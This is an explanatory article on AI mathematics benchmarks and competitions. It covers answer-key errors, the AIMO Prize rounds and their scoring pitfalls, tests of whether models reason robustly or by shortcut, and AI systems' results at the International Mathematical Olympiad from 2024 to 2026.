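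Errors of this kind distort the comparison between models. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong, so the strongest models lose the most. FrontierMath asks for a final answer that a program can check, which avoids the difficulty of grading proofs but depends on a correct answer key. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 problems private, which limits contamination but leaves fewer outsiders who could notice a mistake. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the private problems.

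The problem extends beyond mathematics. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions. They found that the key had the wrong answer for 63 of the 69 disputed questions.

### Can models do without records of discovery?

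Recording how mathematicians think is slow and expensive. A cheaper approach is to give a model many problems with checkable answers and reward it for correct ones, so that it develops useful habits without being shown them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported doing this with a model called R1-Zero, which had been trained on a great deal of human text but received no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. Its score on a competition for American high-school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its written reasoning grew longer and began to include rechecking and second attempts, which are some of the material that the copilots paper proposed people record.

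Proof assistants extend the same method from answers to whole proofs, because a computer can reward any proof that passes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models in the proof assistant Lean on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one on its own, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI counts 17 of the 68 as solved since then, including solutions found without AI.

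Two out of 68 is a low score, but no mathematician had solved any of these problems when Bloom selected them. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven right on a different set of ten research-level questions.

These results count against part of the copilots paper. In December 2024, Frieder and colleagues considered fully automated mathematicians out of reach, and unlikely ever to exist without better datasets. Less than two years later, a model was settling open problems unaided. The leading companies may have collected some records of mathematical work, but they don't publish their training data. Still, it now looks doubtful that models need motivated proofs if the aim is only to find proofs. Frieder and colleagues had acknowledged in their conclusion that a purely formal approach with clever search might succeed.

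Their case is stronger for explanation. Lean accepts both the polished proof of Cantor's theorem and the motivated one, so a model trained only on whether Lean accepts its proofs gets no reward for explaining where $D$ came from. The same is true of a model rewarded only for correct final answers. Training on motivated proofs might help, but in their own trial they only prompted existing models.

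## Testing models on unseen Olympiad problems

ChatGPT had done especially badly on the olympiad problems in GHOSTS, and two of Frieder's projects from 2024 involve such problems. *The IMO Small Challenge* (Frieder and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of competition problems in ordinary language. They are harder than those in MATH but easier than those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school students. In early 2024, most language models would have scored close to zero on real IMO problems, so those problems would have been of little use for comparing models.

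*Newclid* (2024), which other researchers led, is a program that proves geometry theorems by applying fixed rules to known facts until it reaches the goal. It rebuilds the rule-based half of Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry in a form that is easier to use and extend. AlphaGeometry had failed on five of its 30 test problems, and Newclid solved one of those five.

### The AIMO Prize

XTX Markets launched the $10 million AIMO Prize in November 2023. Half of the money is a grand prize for the first AI model to reach IMO gold-medal standard in a competition approved by the organisers. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, a winner must share its work publicly before receiving the money. The prize is independent of the IMO, and its advisers include the Fields medallists Gowers and Terence Tao.

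It is unclear exactly when Frieder became prize manager. He is the first organiser named in the citation for AIMO2, the second competition, which opened in October 2024. His biography in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) also describes him as the founder of Benchmarks & Baselines, a non-profit that tests language models on reasoning. It refers to his doctoral studies at Oxford in the past tense but doesn't say whether he received the degree.

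The grand prize requires written solutions that experts can mark. The three main competitions so far, AIMO1 to AIMO3, were a simpler approximation in which every answer was a whole number that a computer could score. Contestants uploaded a program to the platform Kaggle, which ran it on unseen problems with fixed hardware and a time limit. Answers ranged from 0 to 999 in AIMO1 and AIMO2, and from 0 to 99,999 in AIMO3, so a lucky guess was very unlikely.

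Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and AIMO adviser, defended this format while AIMO2 was running. Buzzard (2024) would happily give no marks for a correct value without an argument in an olympiad that asks for proofs. But even finding the value is meant to be hard in AIMO's problems, so a correct value is worth something.

Hiding the problems prevents contamination, but contestants could still tune their programs to the scores they get back. Kaggle therefore keeps two leaderboards. As *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains, contestants see only their public scores during a competition. Kaggle also calculates a private score for every submission, which it reveals at the end and uses to decide the final ranking. In AIMO3, the two scores came from separate sets of 50 problems.

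### Results from 2024 to 2026

| | AIMO1 (2024) | AIMO2 (2025) | AIMO3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem level | US contests below olympiad level | About national olympiad | National olympiad to IMO |
| Hardware | One P100 or two T4 chips | Four L4 chips | One H100 chip |
| Time for 50 problems | 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Winning private score | 29 | 34 | Below 47 |

Team Numina beat 1,160 other teams to win AIMO1 and received $131,072, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. A team from NVIDIA won AIMO2 and gave its $262,144 prize to charity, as NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports. The winning score rose from 29 to 34, which understates the progress between the two competitions because the problems got harder.

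AIMO3 attracted more than 4,000 teams. A score of 47 would have won about $1.5 million, but nobody reached it, Nakago (2026) told an audience in July in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*. The highest score on the public leaderboard in April was 46, but the final ranking differed a great deal from the public one. Nakago's team at Sakana AI, which NII calls highly ranked, fell from 43 on the public leaderboard to 41.5 on the private one, where each score was the average of two runs. NII reports that the 2026 competition awarded over $2.5 million, but that is more likely the amount on offer, since nobody won the largest prize.

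### How far behind are open models?

In September 2025 Frieder compared AIMO2's open entries with a commercial model, OpenAI's o3-preview, on 50 hidden problems. The headline on the prize's website was *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*. o3-preview solved 43, 46 and 47 problems with increasing amounts of computing power. It solved all 50 if its second-ranked answers also counted. The two best open entries solved 35 each, on stronger hardware than Kaggle had allowed them. All the teams' entries combined solved 47.

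The combined score counts a problem as solved if any team got it right, so it measures something different from OpenAI's score, which it appears to tie. If 1,000 teams each had an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would succeed is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. Even if all 1,000 teams guessed at random between 0 and 999, at least one would be right about 63% of the time. Real teams used similar models and made similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it always favours the larger group.

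Nobody could have submitted the combined entry either, because choosing which team's answer to use for each problem requires the answer key. Comparisons with a single model should use pass@1, the score when a model gets one attempt at each problem. The scores of 43, 46 and 47 are closer to pass@1 because they count one final answer per problem, although o3-preview may have tried several solutions before choosing it. Like the combined 47, the score of 50 depends on the answer key, which is needed to know when to prefer the second-ranked answer.

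*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) compares a commercial score of 50 with the 34 that won AIMO2 and mistakenly attributes the 50 to "sufficient compute". With more computing power, o3-preview reached only 47.

On final answers alone, the best open entries were 8 points behind o3-preview at its cheapest setting and 12 behind at its most expensive. These scores come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the gap was shrinking, but they fit the article's own, more cautious statement that a noticeable distance remained. The open entries' combined score of 47 shows that nearly every problem could be solved by at least one of them.

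Frieder (2025) had made a broader claim that July in *AIMO Remarks*, a talk at a machine learning conference. In the abstract, he argues that open models are rapidly catching up wherever researchers agree on the right benchmark. Where they don't agree, he finds that open and commercial models have similar limitations. The second claim is harder to test, since it is difficult to show that two models are equally limited without an agreed benchmark. But it fits his complaint in the copilots paper that existing datasets leave out most of what mathematicians do.

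### When the right answer loses the vote

AIMO3 showed how much a model's score can suffer when it finds the right answer but a wrong one is submitted. Most teams had their model attempt each problem several times and submitted the most common answer. This works when the right answer is the most common one. But if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer, even though the model will almost certainly find the right one within 20 attempts.

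Nitarach entered gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters. With eight attempts per problem, it averaged 39.3 on the public leaderboard. The organisers tested the same model on the private problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. It solved about 45.5, and about 49 with 100 attempts. The gap of about six points between 39.3 and 45.5 is approximate because the two sets of problems differ, but it suggests that choosing the right answer from the attempts was a large part of the difficulty.

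The obvious remedies didn't help much. Nitarach told the model to use different strategies in different attempts, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, and found no reliable improvement. Before AIMO2, the NVIDIA team had trained a model to compare candidate solutions, but left it out of the winning entry because of the time limit. For AIMO3, the Sakana AI team trained gpt-oss-120b further on difficult problems. Yoshihara (2026) reports in *SOTAのさらに先へ* that the accuracy of an eight-attempt vote on the team's own benchmark rose only from 77.9% to 78.6%.

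Switching to a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered Nitarach's score by about eight points, far more than any change of prompt raised it. Contestants therefore depended heavily on the models that large companies had released, and part of the progress in AIMO3 is due to OpenAI.

Scores also depended on luck. Nitarach submitted the same program 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42. Programs received the problems one at a time in random order, so time spent on one problem could leave too little for a later one. Nakago thinks this format rewarded gambling. In his simulation, if 200 teams enter a program with erratic scores, about four of them reach 45 by chance, and a steadier program with a higher average has almost no chance of winning. He suggests letting programs see all the problems at the start, or letting them give several answers with a confidence for each. A difference of a point or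 two between AIMO3 entries is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Proofs from fully open models

In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest in which experts grade proofs of six IMO-style problems. The contest returns to the expert judgement that GHOSTS relied on, and grading proofs is much closer to the grand prize's terms than checking numerical answers. Only fully open models, with published parameters, training data and code, may enter. Contestants must start from a model in the OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus family.

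This rule excludes gpt-oss-120b and most other strong open-weight models. It should lower the scores, but it lets outsiders check whether a model had already seen a problem and study how the training affected the result. Frieder manages the prize behind the contest, though the announcement doesn't name who designed or graded the contest. NII lists Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University as the winner of a "ProofPilot Prize", which may be from this contest.

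The Fields Model Initiative, which worked with NII on the July event where Frieder spoke, wants to turn the engineering behind AIMO entries into scientific knowledge. It offers researchers computing time, ready-to-run copies of the best AIMO systems and reports on how the winners trained them. AIMO now requires those reports as a condition of taking part, according to the initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page.

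### Robust or spurious reasoning?

In every numerical competition, a model can reach the right number by a shortcut that fails on a slightly different problem. The challenge described on that page deals with this weakness. Entrants receive a problem and a model that answers it correctly, and they predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem were altered. If the model fails on most of the altered versions, its original answer counts as "spurious", and otherwise as "robust".

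Mathematicians produce these versions by turning each problem into a template. One AIMO2 problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. In the template, the sides are variables, and a short program follows the steps of the solution to compute the answer for any suitable values. The organisers can also reword a problem, rename its variables, add typos or irrelevant facts, or remove a condition so that it has no solution.

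Štefánik and colleagues give examples of what this does to current models. Rewording the triangle problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. Typing errors in another problem reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. One Qwen model's accuracy fell from 100% to 10% when a problem no longer had a solution. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such failures are. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts each. With so few attempts, a fall from six successes to three could easily be chance. The Qwen model's drop is too large to be easily explained by chance, but noticing that a problem has no solution is a different skill from solving problems.

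In the organisers' own first attempts, a classifier based on the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time and one based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first result has a margin of error of 7.5 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. Entrants may use outward signs such as word probabilities as well as internal activity, so a winning method might predict failures well without explaining the reasoning behind them.

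Frieder is on the challenge's advisory board, where he helps design the infrastructure and arrange access to AIMO's models and data. The test set has 30 unpublished problems from the AIMO3 organisers. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 December.

### AI at the Olympiad itself

While AIMO required numerical answers, other AI systems were writing full proofs for IMO problems. Two Google DeepMind systems came within one point of gold in 2024, using formal proofs and specialised geometry software. From 2025 the leading systems worked in ordinary language.

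| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Gold cut-off | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | Certified by the IMO |
| 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | 29 | Official IMO graders |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 29 | Blind grading in a company's test |
| 2026 | FM-Pochi-32B | 21 | 29 | Former contestants |

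Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not officially enter the 2025 IMO, and Scientific American describes how it recruited its own graders. Google's and OpenAI's systems each solved five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that this result was less informative than it looked, because that year's exam had five relatively easy problems and one extremely hard one, so systems with a wide range of abilities would have received the same score.

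By 2026 the best commercial models had perfect scores, and open-weight models were reaching gold, which only closed models had done at the 2025 Olympiad. An open model's 30 is still well below a perfect 42. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, from the software company Cline, reports that Cline ran DeepSeek V4 Flash for 12 cents, about 140 times less than Claude Fable 5 cost.

The lowest score in the table, from *FM-Pochi-32B*, is in some ways the most relevant to AIMO's new contest because the model is built on OLMo, one of the permitted families. It was built with resources from the Fields Model Initiative and NII. Its training finished before the 2026 Olympiad began, so the problems can't have been in its training data. It got full marks on three of them and none on the others, enough for bronze. On the 2025 problems it scored 30, enough for silver that year, but another AI model did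 the grading, and those problems had been public for a year.

NVIDIA's experience is a good reason to be careful with AI grading. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes hundreds of proofs for each problem, has models criticise them, and revises the best ones. During the search, it accepted a proof only if all 16 of its checks found no fault. The system and a separate panel of AI models both estimated its final score at about 32. The official graders gave it 30, because two of the six proofs deserved only one point each. More AI graders might not have caught the errors, since both groups of models had overrated the same proofs.

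The system used about 4,800 chip-hours on six problems, while an AIMO3 entry had five chip-hours for 50 problems. AIMO's scores therefore measure how well open models perform with little compute, and are weak evidence of the best they can do.

NVIDIA released the trained models, the data for their final stages of training and the code. An open system with an official IMO gold is very close to what XTX Markets set out to encourage in 2023. But the $5 million prize, which is not formally part of the IMO, is for a model that wins gold in a competition approved by AIMO.
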